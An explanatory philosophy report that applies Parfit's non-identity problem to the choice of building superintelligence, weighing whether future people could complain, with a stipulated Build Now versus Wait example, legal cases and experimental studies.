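# The Non-Identity Problem and Future People's Objections to Building Superintelligence

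## Parfit's argument and the decision to build superintelligence

The non-identity problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about choices that determine who will exist. Some of these choices lead to worse lives in the future, but the people who live those lives would never have existed if the choice had gone the other way. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to find anyone the choice made worse off, and so hard to say what was wrong with it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) named the puzzle in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons*. His examples were teenage pregnancy and the depletion of natural resources. The decision whether to build superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, is a choice of the same kind, because either outcome will affect who is later born.

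Campaigners who want superintelligence prohibited until it is safe and has public support often speak for humanity's future as well as for themselves. The non-identity problem casts doubt on a natural idea behind such appeals, that future generations would have grounds for complaint against us if we built superintelligence recklessly.

### What the campaigners ask for

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording and remarks from signatories. The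 AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asks that the public have a stronger say in "decisions that will shape our collective future". The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. The Statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day and about 134,000 by mid-2026, according to the institute's own list of open letters.

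Some politicians have since gone further and proposed banning superintelligence. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit it, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* by Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for such laws. Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI threatens "the very future existence of the human race", and he plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*.

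On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which would loosen as safety methods improve. They added that the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

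The Statement's signatories are comparing superintelligence soon with superintelligence later, if at all, while the sponsors of a permanent ban are comparing it with a world that never has it. The difference matters little here because both comparisons are between futures with different people in them.

A *complaint* here means a moral objection that a particular person can make to an act because of what it did to them. Someone who has such a complaint has *standing*. (Legal standing, which means being allowed to sue, is a separate and narrower matter.) Not all moral objections are complaints. One can object to felling an old forest without supposing that it left anyone in particular worse off. But a campaigner who speaks on behalf of our great-grandchildren seems to be passing on a complaint of theirs, and a complaint must belong to a particular person.

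People alive today could clearly object to the decision on their own behalf. Miotti quotes an engineer who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nearly everyone killed in such a disaster would be someone already alive today, who could make the ordinary complaint that the decision harmed them. The doubt is about whether people conceived after the decision could make the same complaint.

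### Why a different choice means different people

Parfit argues that people can have a complaint about an act done before they existed. In his example, a man leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. He has harmed the child, because the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt if he had buried the glass safely. Distance in time excuses him no more than distance in space would. A man who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and hits someone he could not see is still negligent.

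The case is easy because burying the glass would not have changed which child came walking. With larger choices, we cannot assume that the same people would exist whatever we chose.

Parfit's reason is his *Time-Dependence Claim*, which says that if your parents had not conceived you when they did, you would in fact never have existed. Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm cell, and the sperm cell was one among millions. If your parents had conceived a child at another time, different cells would have met, and the child would have been a different person, as a brother or sister is. Parfit cites a woman who found it fascinating to wonder who we would have been if our parents had married other people, and he answers "no one".

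Parfit worded the Time-Dependence Claim cautiously. If you had been conceived a few seconds later, the egg would have been the same and only the sperm different, and one could argue about whether the resulting child would still have been you. So he set the margin at a month, by which time the egg would have been different too. He also claimed only what would in fact have happened, and left open what was possible in principle. Some philosophers go further and hold the *Origin View*, on which no person could have grown from any pair of cells but the one they actually grew from. They accept the Time-Dependence Claim, and Parfit argues that anyone with a plausible view of personal identity should accept it too.

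The philosopher Gregory Kavka, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, called this the "precariousness" of existence. Each of us could easily never have existed. If your parents had, for their child's sake, waited a few years until they had more money and patience, the child would have had a better start than you did but would not have been you. The same is true of earlier generations, so a well-meant change in any ancestor's conduct would probably have prevented you from existing.

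Social policies, like a postponed pregnancy, change who is born, but they do so across whole populations. They change the details of people's lives, and so whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit argues that the share of people who owe their existence to the policy grows, like ripples in a pool, until after one or two centuries it includes everyone in the community. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented.

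The arrival of superintelligence would be at least as large an event as the railways. Consider what it would touch:

- Work. People would lose jobs, find others or stop needing them. They would move house, or not move, and meet different partners.
- Travel. Changes in the cost and purpose of journeys would alter who is at home on a given night, and with whom.
- Health. New treatments would let some people have children who otherwise could not, and let others wait longer. Some people who would have died young would live to become parents.
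- The timing of births. A couple frightened about the future may put off a child for five years, and a couple who suddenly feel rich may have one at once.

Most babies born in the first nine months or so after the decision would be the same either way, since their parents had already conceived them. After that, the two futures would increasingly contain different people. On the Origin View this happens almost immediately, because a couple who stay up an hour later to watch the news can conceive a different child. Parfit's more cautious version claims only that a child conceived more than a month earlier or later would be a different person. On that version the change takes longer, but a rough calculation suggests not very long. Suppose, generously, that half of the first generation conceived after the decision would have existed either way. A child in the next generation can exist in both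 futures only if both parents do. If people pair up without regard to this, that is true of at most a quarter of couples, who must also have met and conceived in the same month in both futures. In the third generation, at most one person in sixteen could exist in both. Within a century or so, almost everybody would owe their existence to the choice.

Deciding not to build superintelligence would also change who is born. A prohibition would send money and engineers elsewhere and preserve jobs that machines would otherwise have taken, which would affect who meets whom and when they conceive children. No option leaves the later population as it "would have been". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the corresponding point about climate policy, that strong action now probably makes no particular future person better off because it brings different, better-off people into existence.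 By the same reasoning, a successful campaign against superintelligence would not make anyone's great-grandchildren better off, because the great-grandchildren born after it, whose lives might well go better, would be different people from those born without it.

A decision with this effect is *identity-affecting*. It would almost certainly also change how many people exist, which would make it what Parfit calls a Different Number Choice.

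### Depletion

Parfit relies most on a case about natural resources. A community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. Compared with conservation, depletion would make the quality of life slightly higher over the next two centuries but much lower for many centuries after that, because people would have to find alternatives to what their predecessors used up.

Parfit distinguishes two versions of Depletion. In Greater Depletion, people living more than two centuries from now have a quality of life about equal to our average over the next hundred years. In Lesser Depletion, they are much better off than we are now. In both versions, their lives are worth living, but their quality of life is far lower than Conservation would have made possible.

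The people of the next two centuries gain from Depletion, so if the choice is worse for anyone, it must be for people who live later. Suppose a woman born three hundred years after the choice spends much of her life coping with shortages. If the community had chosen Conservation, she, her parents and her grandparents would never have existed. To say that Depletion is worse for her, we would have to say that her life, which is worth living, is worse for her than never having existed.

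Parfit puts this question in two ways, because philosophers disagree about whether bringing someone into existence can benefit them. If it cannot, Depletion left the woman neither better nor worse off. If it can, Depletion benefited her by giving her a life worth having. She is not worse off on either view, and nor are the millions of people who live alongside her. A community that understood the case would know in advance that its choice would not be worse for anyone who ever lives.

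Parfit accepts that nobody could foresee the effects of a policy in such detail, but he thinks this does not matter, because similar effects are sometimes predictable and the artificial simplicity of the case keeps attention on the moral question. The puzzle also arises when the losses are severe. In the Risky Policy, another case from the same book, buried nuclear waste kills people centuries later.

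A rush to superintelligence could resemble Parfit's Depletion case. People alive now might get cures and wealth decades sooner, while people born later lived in a world run by systems that nobody could correct any more. This could well be the Lesser version of Depletion. Later people might be richer and healthier than we are, and so not look like victims, perhaps not even to themselves. They might still be much worse off than the different people who would have existed if our generation had been more patient.

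The parallel is imperfect in an important way, because depletion benefits everyone alive when the community chooses it, whereas superintelligence might kill the people alive when it is built. This risk gives existing people strong objections of their own, so the case against haste can seem to rest on later people's objections when it actually rests on those of existing people. To find out what later people's objections add, we have to temporarily set aside the danger to existing people.

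### The argument in steps

Applied to superintelligence, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Building superintelligence now, instead of holding off, changes who exists: nearly everyone conceived afterwards would otherwise never have lived.
2. Those people have lives worth living, lives in which the good outweighs the bad for the person who lives them.
3. To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
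4. An act is wrong only if it is bad for someone, that is, only if it harms someone.
5. So building superintelligence now does no wrong, as far as its effects on later people go.

The qualification in the last line is needed. Nothing here excuses what the builders may do to people who are alive already.

Premise 2 is partly a forecast and could be false. If superintelligence made future people suffer so much that it would have been better for them never to have lived, they would have a complaint on the most conventional grounds. The premise must also be combined with the assumption that living a life worth living is not worse for a person than never existing. Most philosophers grant this, for the reasons given in the discussion of Depletion. Extinction raises a separate difficulty, because if superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no later people for the premise to describe.

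Premise 3 gives the *comparative* account of harm. It fits the case of the broken glass, where we compare the child's actual afternoon with the one the same child would have had otherwise. The woman three centuries later would never have existed under the other choice, so we have nothing to compare her actual life with.

Premise 4 is the *person-affecting restriction*, the belief that, in Parfit's phrase, "what is bad must be bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a careful version, in which a choice is wrong, and makes one future worse than another, only if it is bad for at least one person who does or will exist in that future. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since some choices are bad for someone and still permissible. The restriction covers harm to people not yet born, such as the child in the wood, but excludes losses that fall on nobody.

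The restriction has considerable appeal. Jan Narveson, one of its early defenders, held that morality favours "making people happy" and is neutral about "making happy people". Most of us think this way about having children. A couple who stop at three children, when they could have had a happy fourth, have not let that child down. The principle behind this sensible verdict also implies, uncomfortably, that the community that chose Depletion did nothing wrong.

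Most families of replies reject a premise or a step in the reasoning, and three of them reject premise 4, each on its own grounds. The table follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's grouping, except that it gives harm and rights a row each:

| Reply | What its defenders reject |
|---|---|
| Accept the result ("bite the bullet") | None of the premises; they deny that the choice was wrong |
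| Other accounts of harm | Premise 3: someone can suffer harm without being worse off than they would have been |
| Rights | Premise 4: an act can wrong a person without harming them |
| Other descriptions of who is affected | Premise 1, or its relevance: "whoever is born" can be worse off, even if no named individual is |
| Probability | The step from premise 1 to "nobody is worse off": a given person may have been no likelier to exist under the bad choice |
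| Impersonal reasons | Premise 4: an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone |
| Motives and character | Premise 4: recklessness or greed can make an act wrong whatever its effects |

Only some of these replies would help the campaigner who speaks for future generations. Those who reject premise 3 or appeal to rights hope to show that later people have a complaint in the full sense. Those who appeal to impersonal reasons or to the builders' motives can condemn the decision to build superintelligence even if they concede that no later person has a complaint.

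### A test for moral theories

Parfit rejected the conclusion as very implausible. He thought most people who consider Depletion would agree that the great lowering of the quality of life provides at least some moral reason against choosing it. Since he accepted that the choice is worse for no one, he concluded that the person-affecting restriction must be false. He also reported that noticing the problem did not make him any less concerned about effects on future generations, an attitude he called the No-Difference View.

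Any moral theory must therefore pass a test, which is to explain why there is a reason not to choose Depletion. A theory on which the only objection to a choice is that it made somebody worse off fails this test. Parfit called the theory that would pass in full *Theory X*, and he does not claim in this chapter to have found it. He also rejected the charge that the problem is a quibble. He admitted that it arises from superficial facts about human reproduction, but argued that since these facts are true, we cannot keep saying that a policy like Depletion is against the interests of future people when we know that it is not.

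How much the test proves depends on how firmly one holds the verdict about Depletion. Some cases of this kind are less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether your parents acted wrongly in having you if one of them could have had a child with better prospects by a partner with better genes. Many people would say that they did not, and the few philosophers who accept the argument's conclusion can begin their defense with this case. It is harder to say that causing centuries of avoidable shortage is not wrong. Still, logic alone does not settle which premise to reject. Parfit rejected the restriction. Someone who finds it more certain than any account of harm can use the same argument to reject premise 3, and someone who finds all four premises more certain than the verdict can accept the conclusion. This last position has practical uses. For example, the philosopher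 Nick Bostrom has asked when it would be best to build superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count.

The verdict needs more care for superintelligence than for resources, because most people who are alarmed about AI fear for themselves and their children. A fair test excludes that fear. In such a test, building superintelligence at once would benefit everyone now alive and harm none of them, but people born from the next century on would live tolerable lives under machines they could not control. If we waited, different people could live much better lives. Anyone who still sees a reason to wait agrees with Parfit. On his view the reason is real, but it is not a complaint that any later person could make, and a campaigner who presents it as one misdescribes it.

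## Setting out the options and sorting the people affected

Philosophers who dispute Parfit's verdict often use their own cases, and their views are hard to compare because the facts differ. From here on, this report uses one example with the same facts throughout. A government must choose between two options. Under *Build Now*, companies build superintelligence at once. Under *Wait*, they build it only after thirty years of safety work, and only with public support. The table gives the chance of each outcome.

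| Outcome | Level of each later life | Chance under Build Now | Chance under Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | no later lives | 10% | 2% |
| Misery | −20 | 1% | 0% |
| Comfort without self-government | 40 | 29% | 8% |
| Flourishing | 80 | 60% | 90% |

These figures are stipulated for the sake of argument. Nobody knows the real chances, and a reader who thinks 10% is far too high or too low can substitute another number and ask the same questions.

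A level measures how good a life is for the person who lives it, and lives above 0 are worth living. Parfit assumed that such comparisons are only rough, so no conclusion should depend on the difference between 40 and 45. At level 40, people are healthy and well-off, but machines run their world and nobody can correct the machines. People in misery also lack self-government, which will matter for objections about liberty rather than welfare.

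The example has 8 billion existing people, slightly fewer than the 8.30 billion that StatisticsTimes' *World population* gives for July 2026. It has 10 billion later people, or none if humanity dies out. The number of later people would in reality differ between the options, but the example holds it at 10 billion to avoid questions about population size. The example also ignores the about 4 billion people who would be born during the thirty years of Wait. A disaster at the end of that period would kill them rather than prevent their existence, but the example treats extinction as leaving no later people under either option.

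### Who would exist either way

*Existing people* are those alive or already conceived when the government decides. At current birth rates, about 100 million of them are still in the womb. The line falls at conception only because conception settles which person will be born. It implies nothing about the moral status of an embryo.

*Later people* are those conceived after the decision. Nearly all of them owe their existence to it, but a few conceived soon after it would have existed whichever option the government chose. A careless choice can make these few worse off, like the child wounded by broken glass in Parfit's example.

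People who suffer exactly the same thing can fall into different groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher David Heyd, gives the example of someone who buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child. If burying the glass changed the moment of conception, then by the usual reasoning it did not make things worse for that child, who would otherwise not exist, but it can still make things worse for a neighbour's child. Similarly, an engineer who helps to build superintelligence might conceive a daughter two years later. The toddler next door could complain of being worse off because of the engineer's work, but the daughter could not, even if the two girls grow up to live equally constrained lives.

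### How fast the two populations diverge

The sooner the decision affects who is conceived, the fewer later people would have existed either way. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) explain in *The Paralysis Argument* how even trivial actions can change who is conceived. A man releases about 200 million sperm at once, and a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg. Anyone who drives to the supermarket slightly slows or speeds up many other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day.

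They estimate that an act which even slightly affects 700,000 person-days (a person-day is one day in one person's life) has probably altered a conception. This estimate looks cautious. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French institute for demographic studies, gives birth rates for 2026 that imply about 127.5 million births a year in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America. North America and Oceania bring the total to roughly 130 million. At that rate, 700,000 person-days include about thirty conceptions that lead to a birth, so the estimate would hold even if the act left most of those conceptions unchanged.

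News that a government had approved superintelligence would disturb far more than 700,000 person-days. If a billion people heard it on the first day and talked about it over dinner, they would include the parents of about 45,000 children who would otherwise have been conceived that day. If the news and its effects took a month to reach nearly everyone, and every disturbed conception produced a different child, at most about 11 million people conceived after the news broke would have existed with or without the approval.

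On Parfit's more cautious version of the Time-Dependence Claim, only a shift of more than a month in the time of conception makes a different person. Such a shift takes a larger change in people's lives, such as a new job or a postponed wedding. Suppose, as a guess, that the share of conceptions that still match falls by one fifth each year after the decision. After one year 80% would match, and after ten years about 11%. Over all future years, the matching conceptions would add up to four years' worth of births, or some 520 million people. So even on this version, only about 5% of the 10 billion would have existed either way. The rest of the example ignores them.

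MacAskill and Mogensen think hundreds or thousands of years would pass before everyone affected by a single everyday act, such as a trip to the supermarket, also owed their existence to it. Such a trip can harm people who would have existed anyway, because it leads to the birth of a few people who would otherwise never have lived, and some of them later cause car accidents that injure others. But the trip disturbs few lives at first, so its effects take a long time to spread through the whole population. Superintelligence would reach almost everyone within a few years, so Parfit's figure of one or two centuries for an ordinary social policy is probably too long for superintelligence.

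### Who can say they are worse off

Existing people can still make the ordinary complaint that Build Now may kill them. In the example, Build Now kills an expected 0.8 billion existing people. Wait kills an expected 0.16 billion at most, and in practice fewer, because many of them would die of other causes within thirty years.

The same is true of infants. A six-month-old cannot understand the decision, but she exists whichever option the government chooses, and we can compare her life under each. Under Wait, she would be thirty when superintelligence arrived. If Build Now killed her in early childhood, she would lose decades of life. If she grew up under machines that nobody can correct, she might lose a say in how her society is run. Someone else, such as a parent or guardian, would have to make the complaint for her, but it would still be hers. Whether the benefits to existing people outweigh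 such complaints is a separate question.

Later people are in a different position. The table below multiplies the 10 billion by the chance of each outcome.

| Expected number of later people | Build Now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| In misery | 0.1 billion | 0 |
| In comfort without self-government | 2.9 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Flourishing | 6.0 billion | 9.0 billion |
| Total | 9.0 billion | 9.8 billion |

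On the comparative view, only those in misery have a complaint, since the 2.9 billion have lives worth living and would not have existed under Wait. The expected number of complaints from later people is therefore 0.1 billion under Build Now and zero under Wait. Heyd would reject even those 0.1 billion complaints, because he thinks we cannot meaningfully compare a life, however bad, with never existing.

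The expected figure of 0.1 billion represents a 1% chance that 10 billion people will suffer and a 99% chance that nobody will. If the government builds superintelligence and the result is comfort without self-government, no later person has a comparative complaint about the decision.

### Roberts's argument from probability

Many people find that result hard to accept, and the philosopher Melinda Roberts argues that it rests on a mistake about probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates her argument with a case from Kavka. A couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand him over at birth as a slave, in exchange for $50,000. The child, Harry, has a life worth living. By the usual reasoning, the contract did not make him worse off, because without it the couple would almost certainly have had a different child.

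Roberts's first reply is that we should ask how well off Harry *could* have been, not only how well off he *would* have been. No law of physics prevented the couple from refusing the contract and conceiving in the same way at the same moment, and Harry would then have been born free. She thinks this possibility counts even though the couple could not have identified the right moment in advance.

Before the couple chose, Harry was very unlikely to be born, either free or as a slave, because they could not predict exactly when they would conceive with or without the contract. The usual reasoning treats his existence under the contract as certain, which we know only in hindsight, and compares it with his tiny chance of existing if they refused. Before the choice, his chances of existing were about equally small either way, and his life would have been much better if he had been born free. Refusing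 the contract therefore had the higher expected value for Harry.

The same reasoning applies to a later person in the running example. Call her Ada, and let *p* be the tiny chance that she in particular is born if humanity survives. Suppose *p* is the same under both options, and count her never existing as 0. Her expected level under each option is then:

- Build Now: *p* × (0.01 × −20 + 0.29 × 40 + 0.60 × 80) = 59.4*p*
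- Wait: *p* × (0.08 × 40 + 0.90 × 80) = 75.2*p*

Ada's prospects were better under Wait, however small *p* is. If she ends up at level 40 under Build Now, she can say that she could have been at 80, and that the government rejected the option that was better for her in expectation. On this reasoning, everyone below level 80 under Build Now has a complaint, so the expected number of people with complaints is 3.0 billion instead of 0.1 billion. People at level 40 under Wait have no complaint, because their prospects were worse under Build Now.

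One could object that this changes the meaning of harm, which is supposed to depend on what would have happened otherwise. Roberts answers that most theorists already reject this simple "but for" test, and that the First Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, rejected it in the 1930s. The test gives strange results in a case MacAskill and Mogensen describe, where an arms dealer sells weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that a less scrupulous competitor would otherwise make the sale. The dictator's victims are no worse off than if the dealer had refused, yet the dealer seems to wrong them. An AI company relies on the same test when it defends itself by saying its rivals would build superintelligence anyway.

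Even so, doubts about the test do not help Ada much. The dictator's victims exist whoever sells the weapons, and they would have been better off if nobody had sold any. For Ada to be better off, the government would have to choose Wait, and all her ancestors conceived after the decision would still have to come to exist exactly as they did under Build Now. The government could choose Wait, but it could not ensure that the same people would be conceived.

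Suppose a friend can buy you a ticket in one of two lotteries with the same long odds, one with a $40,000 prize and the other with an $80,000 prize. She buys the ticket for the smaller prize, and you win. You can fairly say that she bought you the worse ticket, but not that she left you worse off, because you would almost certainly have won nothing with the other ticket.

Roberts would reply that your prospects at the time of the choice are what count. But someone with good prospects can still have a complaint. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss the philosopher Frances Kamm's example of a town that considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian if that is necessary to save more patients on board. Everyone in the town may be safer, in expectation, with the ambulance than without it, yet most people think it would be wrong for the town to use it. The pedestrian it kills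 has a complaint, even though the ambulance had improved their prospects. It is then unclear why poor prospects should give a complaint to someone who is not harmed.

The calculation for Ada also applies to every other possible person with the same chance of existing, including the countless people who are never born under either option. It gives a strong reason to prefer Wait, but little of that reason is specific to Ada. The argument also does not cover everyone. Suppose a couple can conceive only with a fertility treatment that superintelligence invents, and will be too old to use it in thirty years. Their son had no chance of existing under Wait, so he has no complaint on Roberts's account, although he lives in the same world as Ada. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that similar cases, in which a child could not exist without a genetic disorder, are less troubling because it is less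 clear that anyone acted wrongly. That is harder to say in the son's case, because the decision that lowered Ada's prospects also produced the world he lives in.

### A chain from parents to children

In *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation* (1992), the economist Richard Howarth begins his argument with children who are already alive. The argument does not require comparing a person's life with their never having existed.

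We owe these children a decent start in life. When they grow up, they will owe the same to their own children, whoever those turn out to be. We wrong them if we leave the world in such a state that they cannot meet that obligation without giving up a decent life themselves. So what we owe to existing children includes leaving them able to provide for the next generation, which must in turn be able to provide for the one after it, and so on. Each obligation holds between people whose lives overlap, and the argument does not require anyone to complain about a decision that brought them into existence.

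The argument fits superintelligence quite well. Suppose Build Now leads to comfort without self-government. A girl who is five at the time of the decision loses the chance to help govern her society and the ability to pass that chance on to her children. Many parents would regard the second loss as at least as serious as the first. She can complain of both because she would also have existed under Wait.

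It is less clear how far the chain reaches. Suppose the machines serve people well for 150 years and only then become impossible to correct. The five-year-old can give her children everything she had, and they can do the same for theirs. To find a wrong done to her, Howarth must say that she owes her children both a good start and the assurance that every later generation will be able to provide one, which is a lot to owe. A parent is not usually at fault for failing to provide what nobody in her position could, so it is doubtful that she has failed in a duty, or that we have wronged her by making that duty impossible to fulfil.

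If the chain holds, it gives existing people more to complain about, but it doesn't give later people a complaint about the original decision. That decision may have wronged Ada's great-grandmother, if she was alive at the time, partly because of what would happen to Ada, but it did not wrong Ada.

Ada can, however, complain about later decisions. Someone conceived in 2030 is a later person relative to a decision made in 2026 but an existing person relative to one made in 2040. If a government in 2040 could restore human control and declines to do so, it may leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Some philosophers defend reparations for slavery with a similar argument. The descendants of slaves would not have existed without slavery, but they did exist when later governments failed to repair its remaining harms. The argument applies only if people can still make such decisions,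 and in the comfortable outcome of the running example they can't, because nobody can correct the machines. Under Wait, people would still have much to decide. By the end of the thirty years, most of the roughly 4 billion people born in the meantime would be existing people, and they would have ordinary complaints if the final approval were reckless.

### Young people in court

Courts hearing climate cases have also relied on the rights of people who are already alive. In *Neubauer v. Germany* (2021), a group that included the young activist Luisa Neubauer challenged a law that set emissions targets up to 2030 and left most of the cuts after that undecided. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld part of their claim. It reasoned that the country would use up so much of its remaining carbon budget by 2030 that the claimants would then face drastic limits on their freedom. The court said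 they were asserting their own rights, not those of unborn people or future generations, who hold no individual rights under the German constitution. It also said that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but that no unborn person can enforce it.

In *Held v. Montana* (2024), the Montana Supreme Court ruled for sixteen young people who had challenged a law that prevented state agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews. The youngest was two when they filed the suit in 2020. Montana's constitution requires the state to maintain a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations", but the claimants' standing rested on their own injuries, such as the effects of wildfire smoke on their health, rather than on harm to people not yet born.

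These rulings do not settle who has a moral complaint, because courts restrict who may sue partly for practical reasons, such as keeping general political disputes out of the courtroom. The rulings do show how a complaint made by existing people can protect later people. If Germany cuts its emissions because a twenty-year-old has a right to her freedom in 2050, people born in 2100 will benefit too. A child alive today could likewise object to Build Now because of the life she expects to lead. Her objection would cover most of this century. If the machines only began to fail people in 2200, no one alive today could object to that on these grounds.

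## What follows if later people have no complaint

If Build Now leads to comfort without self-government, no later person has a complaint on the comparative account. Most philosophers take this as a sign that one of the argument's premises is false. A few accept the conclusion and say that the government does nothing wrong as far as later people are concerned.

### Boonin's defence

David Boonin defends this position in a 2008 article and a 2014 book. He shares the common feeling that choices like Depletion are wrong, but he thinks it misleads us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that when one person's act leaves another badly off in ordinary life, the victim is nearly always worse off than they would otherwise have been, so we learn to treat low welfare as a sign of harm. In non-identity cases, the people who are badly off have not been made worse off, but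 we find this hard to keep in mind, so we react as if they had.

Ada is a later person who lives at level 40 after Build Now. When we hear that the government turned down an option under which people would have lived at 80, we picture Ada herself at 80 and feel that she has lost half of what she could have had. According to Boonin, this is a mistake, because the people at 80 would have been other people.

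Boonin applies his conclusion only to lives that are no worse than no life at all, so later people in misery could still have a complaint. He also doubts that real decisions often fit the argument. *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?* (Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota, 2025) points out that he thinks we do have obligations such as caring for the environment, because a choice that creates people with poor lives almost always affects others too. Someone who agrees with Boonin can therefore condemn Build Now because it kills an expected 0.8 billion existing people, and gives up only the additional objection on behalf of people like Ada.

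Boonin's position has an implication that is hard to accept. If both options were perfectly safe for existing people, he would have to say that a government may make its own citizens' retirement slightly more comfortable even if later people then live at wellbeing level 40, when different people could have lived at 80. He would have to say the same if the later people would live at level 1.

Parfit kept the verdict that Depletion is wrong and gave up the person-affecting restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that philosophers have clearly distinguished low welfare from being worse off since Parfit's book, and they still consider Depletion wrong. This is a weaker defense of the verdict than it looks, because an impression can survive the correct explanation and still be false, just as a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. We can take the stick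 out of the water to check, but we can check a moral intuition only against other moral beliefs, and those include the premises in dispute.

Boonin's explanation shows how the verdict on Depletion could be an error, but a similar explanation could also cast doubt on the restriction he wants to keep, that what is bad must be bad for someone. He thinks we came to link low welfare with harm by generalising from cases where the link happens to hold. Nearly every bad act in ordinary life has a victim, so we could have come to believe the restriction in the same way.

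### Heyd's stronger view

David Heyd, who thinks we cannot compare a life with never existing, goes further than Boonin. He holds that people whose existence is ours to decide have no moral status relative to that decision. There is some sense in this, because a duty to someone seems to need a person to whom we owe it, and until we decide, nothing settles who that person is or whether there will be one. Heyd puts such choices in a separate category, the genethical, where neither "wrong" nor "permissible" applies.

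Heyd rejects the complaints even of later people who live in misery. Many philosophers object that knowingly creating a life of unrelieved suffering is wrong. They are about as certain of this as of anything in ethics, and would sooner give up Heyd's claim about comparisons. Heyd can still object on behalf of people who would have existed anyway and who also suffer or have to care for those who do. But the objection to a miserable life then depends on its effects on other people.

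The Stanford Encyclopedia finds an even stronger claim in some of Heyd's writing, that people lack moral status whenever we could have chosen not to create them, even if we could instead have given the same people better lives. Suppose the companies under Build Now could install a switch that lets people correct the machines, without changing who is conceived. On the ordinary comparative account, leaving it out would harm every later person who needed it. On this reading of Heyd, it would wrong none of them, because the government could also have chosen Wait, and then they would not have existed. The non-identity problem does not support this result, since the same people exist with and without the switch.

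Heyd's category also gives a government little guidance. The government must still choose, and if later people give it no reasons, its reasons must come from people who exist regardless of its choice.

### Do people judge these choices less wrong?

Parfit expected most people to agree that Depletion is wrong even after they understood that it makes nobody worse off. Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues tested a similar claim in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (2019), using an online survey about the Zika virus, which can cause severe brain abnormalities in a fetus. Participants chose between a mosquito control programme, which protects children who would be born anyway, and a contraception programme, which lets women postpone pregnancy so that different, healthier children are born.

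The researchers recruited through *Aeon*, an online magazine, and analysed 763 complete responses. Most participants preferred mosquito control. This would have supported the person-affecting restriction if their reason had been that it helps particular children, but 66% of them said that identity had not influenced their decision. Among those who preferred contraception, 95% said the same. The survey also included two thought experiments adapted from Parfit. Participants were divided on one, but in the other most judged that lowering future people's quality of life would be wrong, harmful and blameworthy, although nobody in particular would be worse off. Doolabh and colleagues conclude that their participants either misunderstood the problem or did not think that harming someone means making them worse off than they would have been. The sample was far from typical, since half of the participants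 had a graduate degree and a fifth had already read about the non-identity problem.

The philosophers Matthew Kopec and Justin Bruner (2022) studied behaviour using the dictator game, in which one player receives a dollar and decides how much to give to another. In the ordinary version, 177 players gave nearly 24 cents on average, and 32% kept everything. In the second version, each of 176 players faced eleven possible recipients, one for each amount from nothing to a dollar in steps of ten cents. Choosing an amount also chose the person who received it, and the other ten never heard about the game. A recipient who got 10 cents could not have got more, because any larger amount would have gone to someone else. These players gave 15.5 cents on average, and 45% kept everything. The share of participants who thought that giving nothing harms the recipient was 45% in the ordinary version and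 19% in the second.

The economist Ben Grodeck described a larger effect in a talk on an experiment he ran with Kopec, Bruner and the philosopher Toby Handfield. Each decision-maker could either share money equally with a recipient, at $10 each, or take $12 and leave $2. In the ordinary version, 26% took the $12. In the other version, if the decision-maker took the $12, the first recipient got nothing and was never told, and the $2 went to a second person who would otherwise have got nothing. In that version, 62% took the $12. The figure was still 59% when the experimenters told the first recipient what had happened, so secrecy seems to explain little of the difference.

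A separate group guessed how acceptable others would find the selfish choice, and many answered that it was very unacceptable. Grodeck infers that people used the trade-off between recipients as an excuse, without believing that it justified their choice. That seems right, but it limits what we can learn about later people from the experiment. The first recipient was a real person who lost $10, which counts as a harm on every account in this debate.

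Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota suspected that Kopec and Bruner's players gave less because there were eleven possible recipients, rather than because the choice determined which of them was paid. People often give less to one member of a group than to a single person. To test this, the researchers had 823 Americans play the ordinary game, Kopec and Bruner's version, and a third version in which a computer picked one of eleven possible recipients at random. In the first game each person played, the amounts given did not differ significantly between versions. Across all three games, players gave about 1.4 cents less in Kopec and Bruner's version than in the ordinary one, and about 1.1 cents less in the random version. The difference between those two reductions was too small to count as evidence for either explanation. Two thirds of players gave the same amount every time, and 12% gave less when their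 choice determined the recipient than when the computer picked at random.

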